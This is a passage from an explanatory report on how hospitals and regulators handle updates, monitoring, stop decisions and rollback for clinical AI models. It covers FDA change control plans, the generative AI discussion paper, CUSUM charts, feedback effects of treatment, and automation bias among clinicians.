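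Shared equipment makes a staged release harder. If the new version scores patients higher and only one ward uses it, patients on that ward will move ahead of equally ill patients from other wards in the scan queue. The hospital can avoid this by using the old score to order the queue for every ward until the release is complete.

### Predetermined change control plans

A maker that has tested an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get that permission before it develops the update.

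As Feng and colleagues describe it, a 2019 FDA discussion paper suggested that a maker could list the changes it expected to make and set out a protocol for making them safely. Once the FDA had approved both, the maker could release updates without further intervention. But the paper included no specific design for the protocol, so Feng and colleagues studied approval rules.

The FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a specific legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker that follows an authorised plan does not need a new submission for each change. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

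A plan has three parts. The last column of the table shows what a maker might write for the deterioration score in the example.

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain once a year on new records, with the same inputs and the same purpose |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release | Release only if the new version is acceptable compared with every earlier one, overall and for each patient group |
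| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Retraining may learn from outcomes that alerts have altered, so reviewers check any group whose predicted risk falls sharply |

The maker could not use this plan to add a new blood test as an input, because the description covers only retraining with the same inputs. It also could not use the plan to start diagnosing sepsis with the score, which would be a new purpose. The maker still has to submit significant changes like these to the FDA, and generally has to submit significant changes to the plan itself. It also can't release a retrained version under the plan if that version fails the tests in the protocol.

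The guidance includes some protection against bio-creep. In the impact assessment, makers assess each modification by comparing the modified device with the original, and they consider the combined effect of all the modifications. But comparing only with the original was one of the weaker rules in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. A maker can add comparisons with every approved version to its protocol, and a hospital can ask whether it has done so.

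The guidance also limits how far changes can accumulate from one product to the next. When a maker seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version updated under the plan.

Makers still seem to retrain few devices after release. Bilionis and colleagues describe a gap between regulation and practice, because makers have reported retraining few of their authorised AI devices. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, the FDA had authorised no device that used continuous learning as of November 2024. The plans have therefore had little testing on continuously learning models, which would change most often.

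### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Change control plans work best when a maker can describe its changes in advance and decide when they happen. Makers of generative devices may be unable to do either. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, considers how to regulate these devices but does not set any policy. It is not draft or final guidance, and it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

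The paper suggests judging risk on two scales: how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, and how independently the software acts. Lenz lists four levels of independence. The examples here are generative tools that might help care for the pneumonia patient.

| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Summarises how her breathing changed overnight |
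| Action-directing | Tells the nurse to call the intensive care team |
| Action-taking, with a professional supervising | Orders a repeat blood test that her doctor can cancel |
| Fully autonomous | Orders the test and changes her treatment without review |

A single product can move between levels. Arnold & Porter gives the example of a conversational tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. The FDA is also considering whether a tool is riskier when its users are patients or general doctors, who may find it harder than specialists to spot a mistake.

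Covington points out that the two scales leave open whether a tool counts as a medical device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, and how the levels relate to the FDA's existing device classes.

**Evidence before and after release.** The FDA is considering a two-stage assessment modelled partly on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm its performance in clinical use, for example through a silent trial, a review of real cases by clinicians or a prospective study. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that a modified device would undergo the tests for the same capabilities again, with the original results as the baseline.

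If a device only has to meet its original standard each time the tests are repeated, it can lose improvements gained since then, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. A maker could also tune its model to pass tests it already knows. Feng and colleagues avoided this by testing each update only on data collected after the maker had proposed it. A regulator could do something similar by adding new cases to the standard tests each time.

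The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that this would save makers time and money while giving the agency more evidence. Lenz doubts this will happen because, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade even where its guidance already allows it. The trade is easier to justify for a tool that summarises records than for one that changes treatment.

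**Updates to someone else's model.** A generative device can change when another company updates the foundation model it relies on. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that this company may influence the model's refusals, output format and version control. Even a change in format could matter in a connected hospital. For example, a coding tool might miss the "no" in "no sign of sepsis" if a drafting tool began to put the phrase under a different heading.

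The FDA is considering a range of controls, from internal records kept by the device maker to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. According to Covington, it also asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to changes in the foundation model. For example, a maker could require notice of every new version and keep using the old one until it has tested the new one. The supplier would have to agree to keep the old version running until then.

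Another proposal is a foundation model device master file. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A file could save many makers from obtaining the same information separately. But it would help with updates only if the developer kept it current, and developers with little medical business may not bother.

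The FDA proposes no separate rules for AI agents. It notes that some may not be medical devices at all, and asks whether those that are devices need extra checks because they carry out several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. This leaves hospitals with a gap in oversight, because an agent that orders tests might be regulated as a device while the agent that schedules them might not be.

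### Disagreement over the proposals

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One dispute is over who should be responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers to be responsible, because makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That is a good argument for having makers test the model itself, but a weaker one for having them test the connections, which the hospital often knows more about than any of the makers.

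The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group whose members include device makers, supports the idea of the two scales but not every possible use of them. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the group asks for objective criteria and worked examples so that makers and reviewers classify similar products alike. It also warns that sharp boundaries could encourage makers to design around a category instead of reducing risk. Addressing both concerns is difficult because clear criteria usually create boundaries. Increasing the required evidence gradually, even where the categories are distinct, would partly resolve this.

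The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency" and wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead. This seems right for a narrow product. But a list of tasks can't cover everything a patient might ask a conversational tool, so that kind of tool probably needs some test of broader behaviour.

*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an existing disagreement about whether new rules are needed. The device industry group AdvaMed argues that the FDA's existing powers are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology says the agency needs to update its routes to market.

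Lenz raises the more practical objection that the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary and that may keep changing. Makers normally write down what a device must do before they decide how to test it. Without those requirements, there is no firm basis for deciding whether an update has passed.

Formal rules may take years. Covington notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed several years later. Until formal rules arrive, makers may learn from individual authorisations what the agency will accept, as they did with the first change control plans.

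### Changes under EU and UK rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) has no direct equivalent of section 515C. Organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class before sale. For many higher-risk devices, the maker also needs the notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance.

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to the American approach. Under Article 43, when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as a "substantial modification" requiring a new assessment if the provider described it in advance in the original assessment and technical documentation. Many AI medical devices would be high-risk under the Act because a notified body must assess them. But the high-risk rules were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027, and Article 43 does not by itself remove the need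 for approval under the device regulation.

The UK has supported predetermined plans mainly through guidance. In 2023 its device regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five non-binding principles for them. A plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be open to users and cover the product's whole life. Great Britain's device rules, which date from 2002, let makers of some low-risk software certify it themselves, so updates to it may get no outside review.

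Because of these differences, different versions of one product can be in use at the same time. A maker might release an update in the United States under its plan while a European notified body is still reviewing it. A hospital in Europe should then check which version an American study tested before relying on the result.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Change control plans apply to devices that go through the FDA. When an American hospital builds a model without going through the agency, no regulator authorises the updates. The same team may build the model and decide whether a new version is good enough.

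Article 5 of the EU Medical Device Regulation allows a hospital to make and use its own device without a notified body if it does not supply the device to another organisation or manufacture it on an industrial scale. The hospital must have a quality management system, explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from its use. Under these conditions, the hospital can choose how it tests each update.

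In England, the national standard DCB0160 applies to NHS organisations that put health software into use, whoever built it. They must assess the clinical risks, record the hazards and assign the work to a trained clinical safety officer. This gives the duty to the organisation that knows how the software connects to other local systems, but it also leaves that organisation judging its own work.

A hospital can voluntarily adopt the three parts of a change control plan. Before retraining a model, it would write down what may change, what tests the new version has to pass and what could go wrong. Someone outside the development team should then decide whether to authorise the update. That person needs access to all the earlier versions, or the hospital could repeat the mistake of comparing each update only with the one before it.

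### Whether anyone approves the whole system

None of the American, European or British rules described here requires an outside body to authorise a hospital's connected AI tools as a set. The EU regulation does require the whole combination to be safe if a maker intends its device for use with other equipment, but this doesn't cover connections the maker never intended, such as the one between the deterioration score and the scan queue. England's standard could cover a group of tools if the hospital chose to assess them together.

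An authorised device may also depend on software that no device regulator has assessed. In 2024 the FDA noted that generative devices may query models that are not themselves medical devices. Authorising the device doesn't mean anyone has reviewed every later change to those models.

The hospital can test the connections itself by replaying a month of records through copies of the connected tools, once with the old version and once with the new. Suppose a new deterioration score raises sensitivity from 80% to 82% with the same specificity, so it passes its own test. But it estimates higher risks for patients in the middle of the range, and the number of patients above the scan queue's 15% cut-off rises from 120 to 180 a month, while the scanner has room for only 130 urgent scans. The hospital should delay the release until it has reset the queue's cut-off and repeated the test, and the people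 who run the scanner should have a say in the decision.

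## Monitoring models in use and withdrawing them

Tests before release cover only past records or a short period of live use, so a hospital also has to monitor a model afterwards and be ready to switch it off. Patient outcomes are the best evidence of whether a model is right, but they are often known too late to protect the first people affected. Hospitals therefore start with information that is available sooner.

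### What to watch, and how soon it arrives

| What to watch | Example for the deterioration score | Available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Share of oxygen readings that are missing or below 85% | Within minutes | A change may not affect accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged each day | Within a day | Sicker patients also raise it |
| Clinicians' responses | Share of alerts that lead to a bedside visit | Within a day | Staff may accept a wrong alert or ignore a right one |
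| Outcomes | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | Days to months | Treatment changes them, and some never reach the record |
| Results by patient group | The same measures for women or for patients over 80 | Weeks to years | Small groups give little evidence |

**Inputs.** *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends paying most attention to the inputs that most influence the predictions. It also suggests monitoring how inputs relate to one another. If software began pairing one patient's pulse with another's oxygen level, the average of each could stay normal while the usual link between them disappeared.

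**Outputs.** A hospital can compare a model's scores this week with its scores from a period when it worked well. For a generative tool, it can also rerun the same test cases each month. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, an older language model, changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, since such models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

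Comparing a model's output with those of other models can also show when it is doubtful. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes a method that compares a product for detecting brain bleeds with five independently built models. Disagreement signals low confidence in the product's output before anyone knows the correct answer, and the method doesn't need access to the product's internal workings. It can't reveal an error that all six models share.

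**Clinicians' responses.** *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes monitoring at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya. A tool called AI Consult rated clinicians' decisions green, yellow or red, and clinicians could change a decision rated red or leave it. Managers could see the inputs, ratings and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, which they summarised in a "left in red" rate. If such a rate rises, clinicians may be ignoring good advice or the advice may have become worse, so someone has to read a sample of cases to find out which.

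**Outcomes.** A model that predicts death within 30 days can't be fully checked for a month. Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it predicts death within five days, as an early warning. Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die within 30 days, but 20 die at home and the hospital never learns of it. The recorded death rate is 8%, so a correct average prediction of 10% looks too high. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that linking predictions to later events takes a lot of resources, but considers it the best way to find out whether a tool helps.

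If women account for five of a ward's 20 weekly alerts, the hospital needs four times as long to collect the same number of alerts for women as for all patients. It can combine several months of results or pool results with other hospitals that use the same version of the model, but either option delays the answer or adds work.

### How a CUSUM chart works

Results vary by chance from week to week, so a hospital needs a way to tell a real change from an unlucky week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from normal until their total is too large to put down to chance.

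Suppose the deterioration score raises 20 alerts a week, and 30% of the flagged patients normally deteriorate. The other 14 alerts are false. The hospital wants to know if this hit rate falls to 20%, which would mean 16 false alerts a week. It uses the halfway point, 15, as its reference:

new total = old total + false alerts this week − 15

If the result is below zero, the hospital sets it to zero so that a run of good weeks can't hide a later problem. In this example, the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5. The hit rate falls to 20% at the start of week 6.

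| Week | False alerts | Minus 15 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 16 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 18 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in the fourth week after the change. A single week's count is weak evidence, because even at the normal hit rate, about one week in 28 would have 18 or more false alerts.

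A lower limit catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms. If the alerts are independent, the averages for this chart are roughly as follows.

| Alarm when the total exceeds | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a fall to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 97 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 7 | 290 weeks | 8 weeks |

The right limit depends on how much harm a faulty model could do in two more weeks and how much time staff have to investigate false alarms. A chart can also work patient by patient. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a model that forecast blood pressure became wrong at the 30th patient, and the alarm sounded at the 35th.

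### When treatment makes a good model look worse

An alert can look false because staff acted on it and prevented the deterioration, yet the chart counts it as the model's mistake. Suppose that, of 100 patients with alerts, 30 would deteriorate without early treatment, and staff prevent this in 10 of them. The record then shows 20 cases of deterioration, so the observed hit rate falls from 30% to 20% although the model has not changed.

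This is the fall the chart above is set to detect. If the hospital based the chart's normal level on a silent trial, the alarm would probably sound within weeks of launch because the alerts were helping.

A real decline can also go unnoticed. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 25 of the 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff have begun to doubt the alerts and now save only five of those 25. The other 20 deteriorate, so the observed hit rate is still 20%.

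### Monitoring patients whom staff did not treat

One way around the problem is to check predictions only for patients who received normal care, since early treatment did not change their outcomes. But staff tend to treat the patients with the highest scores early, so the remaining group is unusually healthy. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, propose comparing predictions with outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk.

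The table shows why this helps. It covers 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% and 100 with a predicted risk of 10%, and both predictions are correct. Staff treat 10 of the low-risk patients in each row, and only their treatment of high-risk patients changes between rows.

| High-risk patients treated | Events in untreated high-risk patients | Events in untreated low-risk patients | Event rate in all untreated patients |
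|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 17% |
| 80 of 100 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 14% |

The overall rate falls when staff treat more high-risk patients, but the rates within each group stay the same. The method also recalculates its alarm limit as patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing.

The method works only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have done equally well without treatment. As with causal models, this assumption fails if doctors choose whom to treat using information that isn't in the record.

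The alternative is to assume time-constant selection bias, meaning that untreated patients may be healthier but the gap stays the same over time. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but only 22% of those left untreated deteriorate. If the untreated rate later falls to 15% and the gap is still 8 percentage points, the true risk has fallen by 7 points. But if doctors have become better at picking out healthy patients, the untreated rate could fall this much without any change in the true risk. The hospital can't confirm either assumption from its monitoring data alone.

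### How too much trust delays detection

Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians with low, medium and high trust in a model that had become inaccurate, mainly for patients with the highest predicted risk. Higher trust generally delayed detection of the error, because clinicians who trusted the model treated nearly all the high-risk patients, leaving few untreated ones in whom the error could be detected.

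Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients a month and needs 50 untreated ones to detect a change. Reaching that number takes one month if staff treat half of the high-risk patients, and ten months if they treat 95%.

A common statistical remedy is inverse weighting, which counts each untreated patient several times to stand in for similar patients who received treatment. If only one in 20 similar patients is untreated, that patient counts 20 times. In the high-trust simulation, this method never detected the change, even though the researchers gave it each patient's true chance of treatment. Their own method did better at low and medium trust, and about as well as a slower Bayesian method at high trust. They also found settings in which trust did not interfere with monitoring.

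Feng and colleagues then replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a locked model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm sounded in late 2020. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed the types of patients having surgery and their general health, so the cause is uncertain. Monitoring of a continually retrained version began in October 2020 and raised no alarm. But its AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, which shows that a model can pass a calibration check and still be of little use.

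The choice of what to measure also affects how quickly monitoring detects a change. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where staff may respond with an early follow-up appointment. Across 12 kinds of sudden change, a chart that ignored the effect of follow-up was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. It was fast partly because follow-up had already lowered the hit rate.

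The most reliable approach checked each patient group for overconfidence, such as predicting an 80% chance of readmission when only 60% of patients were readmitted. This usually worked better than tracking the overall hit rate. Assigning follow-up at random sped up detection only when the model became wrong about patients who received follow-up, because few of those patients would otherwise have provided evidence of such errors. A hospital could therefore improve its monitoring without randomly withholding care, although it would still have to assume conditional exchangeability.

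### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even a perfect measurement of accuracy can't show whether a model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model can harm patients while its ranking of patients stays as good as before or improves. This can happen with a locked model whose original predictions were correct, unlike the self-fulfilling loops that affect retraining.

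In one example, a hospital wants to spare some people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients most likely to benefit.

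The table puts invented numbers on this, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Total survivors | 110 | 90 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises. Withholding treatment has made the two groups' outcomes more different, so the model separates the groups better.

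Whether a rise is good or bad depends on which patients the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

| Before the model | With the model | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
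| Treat no one | Treat those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The deterioration score is closest to the last row. Staff give early treatment to high-risk patients who would not otherwise have received it, so a fall in AUROC may be a sign that the score is working.

Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after use is useless for decisions, because acting on it has not changed any outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. That mismatch would be a warning, but drift could also cause it.

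### Why hospitals need a comparison group

To separate the effect of a model from drift, a hospital has to compare patients whose care used the model with similar patients treated in the same months without it. Randomly assigning patients or wards is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. If 200 patients received radiotherapy under the old policy and 200 under the new one, the hospital would expect 110 survivors in one group and 90 in the other. That difference would only just exceed what chance could produce, so a hospital may need to run the comparison with others.

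Sepsis alerts show why patient outcomes matter more than the hit rate. Research cited by Feng and colleagues found that TREWS, a sepsis warning system, reduced in-hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. The same antibiotics would make some correct alerts look false, because treated patients may not develop the predicted sepsis.

Most hospitals could not run trials continuously, but they can use a trial or a staged introduction to establish that a model helps, then use charts to look for changes that might remove the benefit. A major change in treatment or in how staff use the model would be a reason to repeat the comparison.

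### Monitoring text written by AI

An AI-drafted note has no single outcome to check, so some developers use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that such judges are poor at detecting omissions. In research they cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge might pass a note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

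High agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. If clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. Small changes to a judge can also greatly alter its results. In an audit of three commercial note-drafting tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

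Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of notes, including some that the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts. If 2% of passed notes have a serious omission, a random sample of 150 passed notes has about a 95% chance of including at least one. They also propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge. A rise in disagreement could come from a change in the drafting tool, the judge or the mix of patients. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded helps show whether the judge has changed.

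### Monitoring connected tools

In a connected system, an alarm or update in one tool should prompt checks on the tools that use its output. The hospital's dependency map shows which tools those are.

| Alarm or change | Check next |
|---|---|
| More low oxygen readings | Number of deterioration alerts, and draft notes that mention low oxygen |
| More patients above the score's cut-off | Number of urgent scans, and waiting times for everyone else |
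| New layout in draft notes | Diagnosis codes assigned per note |
| More codes for respiratory failure | Records set aside for the next retraining |

Staff also need to trace each problem back to its source, because the first alarm may appear several steps away from the cause. A rise in codes for respiratory failure, for example, might come from a batch of faulty sensor clips whose false readings reached the notes. Guan and colleagues stress finding the cause before choosing a correction. Retraining the coding tool would leave the faulty clips in use and might adapt the tool to their false readings.

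Monitoring many tools also produces more false alarms. If a hospital runs 40 charts like the example with a limit of 5, it can expect a false alarm every two or three weeks. Raising every limit to 7 reduces the rate to about one every seven weeks, but each chart takes longer to detect a real change. The hospital could keep the lower limit for the most dangerous links, and treat alarms from connected tools as one incident if they occur within a few days of each other.

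Little research supports any particular arrangement. In 2023, Feng and colleagues listed interactions between several algorithms among the problems that researchers still needed to study.

### Attempts to correct models automatically

The US agency ARPA-H's PRECISE-AI programme aims to develop software that detects when a clinical model is getting worse, finds the cause and corrects it "without the need for human oversight". According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI*, the programme also covers better ways to establish each patient's true condition from the record, tell clinicians how uncertain a prediction is, and share data between hospitals. A separate team is meant to verify the results.

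The work is at an early stage. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* lists a planned start of July 2025 and three years for the first two phases. Each team was to start with two clinical uses, test each at three sites, and add two more uses in the second phase. ARPA-H doesn't appear to have published any results as of late 2026.

Automatic correction could create a self-defeating loop without anyone deciding to retrain the model. In the example of 100 alerts, the software might lower the predicted risk from 30% to 20% and remove the alerts that were saving patients.

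*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* measured how often corrections introduce new risks. In one group of hospital patients, detailed corrections resolved 74% of first errors by the next step, compared with 26% when the error was simply rejected. But new potential harm followed 28% of detailed corrections and 19% of rejections. A cautious system would suggest a correction, test it on recent cases and let a person decide whether to release it.

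### How much monitoring takes place

Routine monitoring appears to be uncommon, though most of the evidence concerns products rather than hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for monitoring after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". Stanford HAI similarly reports that hospitals use many radiology tools with limited ways to check their performance.

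None of this gives the share of hospitals that monitor their models. A hospital may monitor a product whose maker had no monitoring plan, or ignore a plan that exists. The Toronto team tracked CHARTwatch after launch and Penda watched its tool every day, so ARPA-H is too sweeping when it claims that no clinical AI model receives regular testing in use and that doctors' intuition is the main way to notice a decline in performance. But the Toronto team and Penda both had unusually close access to the systems they used.

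Mayo Clinic has also built monitoring for a model of its own, Control Tower, which has run on its hospital patients since 2018 to identify those who may need palliative care (Faust, 2024). The model learned to predict palliative care consultations. These are easy to find in the record but hard to interpret as outcomes, because a high score may prompt the consultation that confirms it.

Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that hospitals create units of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff to monitor and maintain their AI. A vendor can pool data from many customers, so it has more cases than a single hospital, but it has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product. The hospital can choose measures that matter locally. Sharing the work is probably best, provided the hospital can see the results and act on them without waiting for the vendor.

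National monitoring is only beginning. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that the FDA has contracted ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. In November 2026 ECRI was still recruiting hospitals, and its chief executive gave no timetable. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them.

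### Deciding when to stop a model

Monitoring protects patients only if someone has the authority to act on it. ECRI's chief executive urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use, and suggests testing the arrangements with drills.

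A hospital should write its stop criteria before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. For the deterioration score, they might look like this.

| Finding | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scores appear in the wrong patients' records | Switch it off immediately | Senior nurse or doctor on duty |
| CUSUM alarm with no known cause | Review recent alerts within three days, and suspend the score if they look unsafe | Monitoring team |
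| Confirmed loss of accuracy in one patient group | Stop using the score for that group | Clinical lead |
| Worse outcomes than in a comparison group | Withdraw it everywhere | Medical director |

An unexplained CUSUM alarm doesn't always justify switching the model off, because stopping a useful model also harms patients. If every 100 alerts save 10 patients and the ward has 20 alerts a week, a three-week suspension would deprive about six patients of that benefit. But good scores from an AI judge are not a reason to keep a tool running. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reversing a release that fails its clinical criteria even if the judge's scores have improved.

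### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means restoring a saved version that worked, including its input conversions and cut-offs. For an agent, it also means restoring the instructions and memory saved with that version. The hospital should test the version on recent records before restoring it, because it may have become outdated since it was last used.

Connected tools can make rollback dangerous, because staff may have adjusted them to suit the faulty output. In the earlier example, an update raised the number of patients who counted as urgent for a scan from 120 to 180 a month. Suppose the hospital brings the number back down by moving the queue's cut-off from 15% to 20%, then finds a fault in the update and restores the old score. If the cut-off stays at 20%, perhaps only 80 patients will count as urgent, and 40 who would have had priority before the update will wait longer.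 The hospital has to restore the old cut-off at the same time as the old score.

Nurses may also have learned to ignore alerts for certain patients, and they need to know when those alerts are reliable again. The hospital should trace the errors the faulty version left behind, such as false diagnoses in signed notes, and keep affected records out of retraining until someone has checked them. It may also need to call patients who missed treatment or waited too long.

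### Working without the model and reporting the fault

The hospital also needs a way to care for patients while the model is off. Nurses could calculate a simpler warning score by hand. If that takes two minutes per patient, one round of a 30-bed ward takes an hour. Hourly rounds would occupy one nurse full-time, while a round every four hours would take six hours a day. The ward would have to accept less frequent scores or bring in more staff.

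The scan queue needs its own fallback, such as a radiologist who sets priorities from the doctors' requests. If the queue treats a missing score as zero, switching off the deterioration score could send the sickest patients to the back. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly warn that disabling an AI judge that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard, and they advise teams to verify the fallback before release.

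Some failures also create a legal duty to report. In the United States, a hospital that learns a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death must tell the FDA and the maker within 10 working days. For a serious injury, it generally reports to the maker. The maker usually has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health.

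These device rules may not cover a drafting or coding tool that the law doesn't treat as a device. The hospital can still report a problem with such a tool to the vendor and to a voluntary network such as ECRI's. When several tools contributed to a problem, the report should list each one with its version and the values that passed between them. For the man whose scan came two hours late, the report should name the sensor and the deterioration score as well as the queue software.

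## Keeping clinicians able to catch errors

Anyone investigating the man's late scan will probably ask why nobody noticed that the woman's oxygen reading was wrong. Hospitals often say that clinicians review what their AI produces. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada and Kaiser Permanente both respond to nurses' complaints by saying their tools support clinicians' judgement. Review protects patients only if clinicians notice wrong outputs. Researchers have tested whether they do by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

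### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem that the software didn't flag. Most experiments test only the first kind of error.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

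| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may come from the benefit of correct suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones. Also in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

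Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The group given the original recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points.

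The comparison group in this trial also had AI advice, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes it as unassisted. The trial therefore can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. But a simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice lowered accuracy below its baseline.

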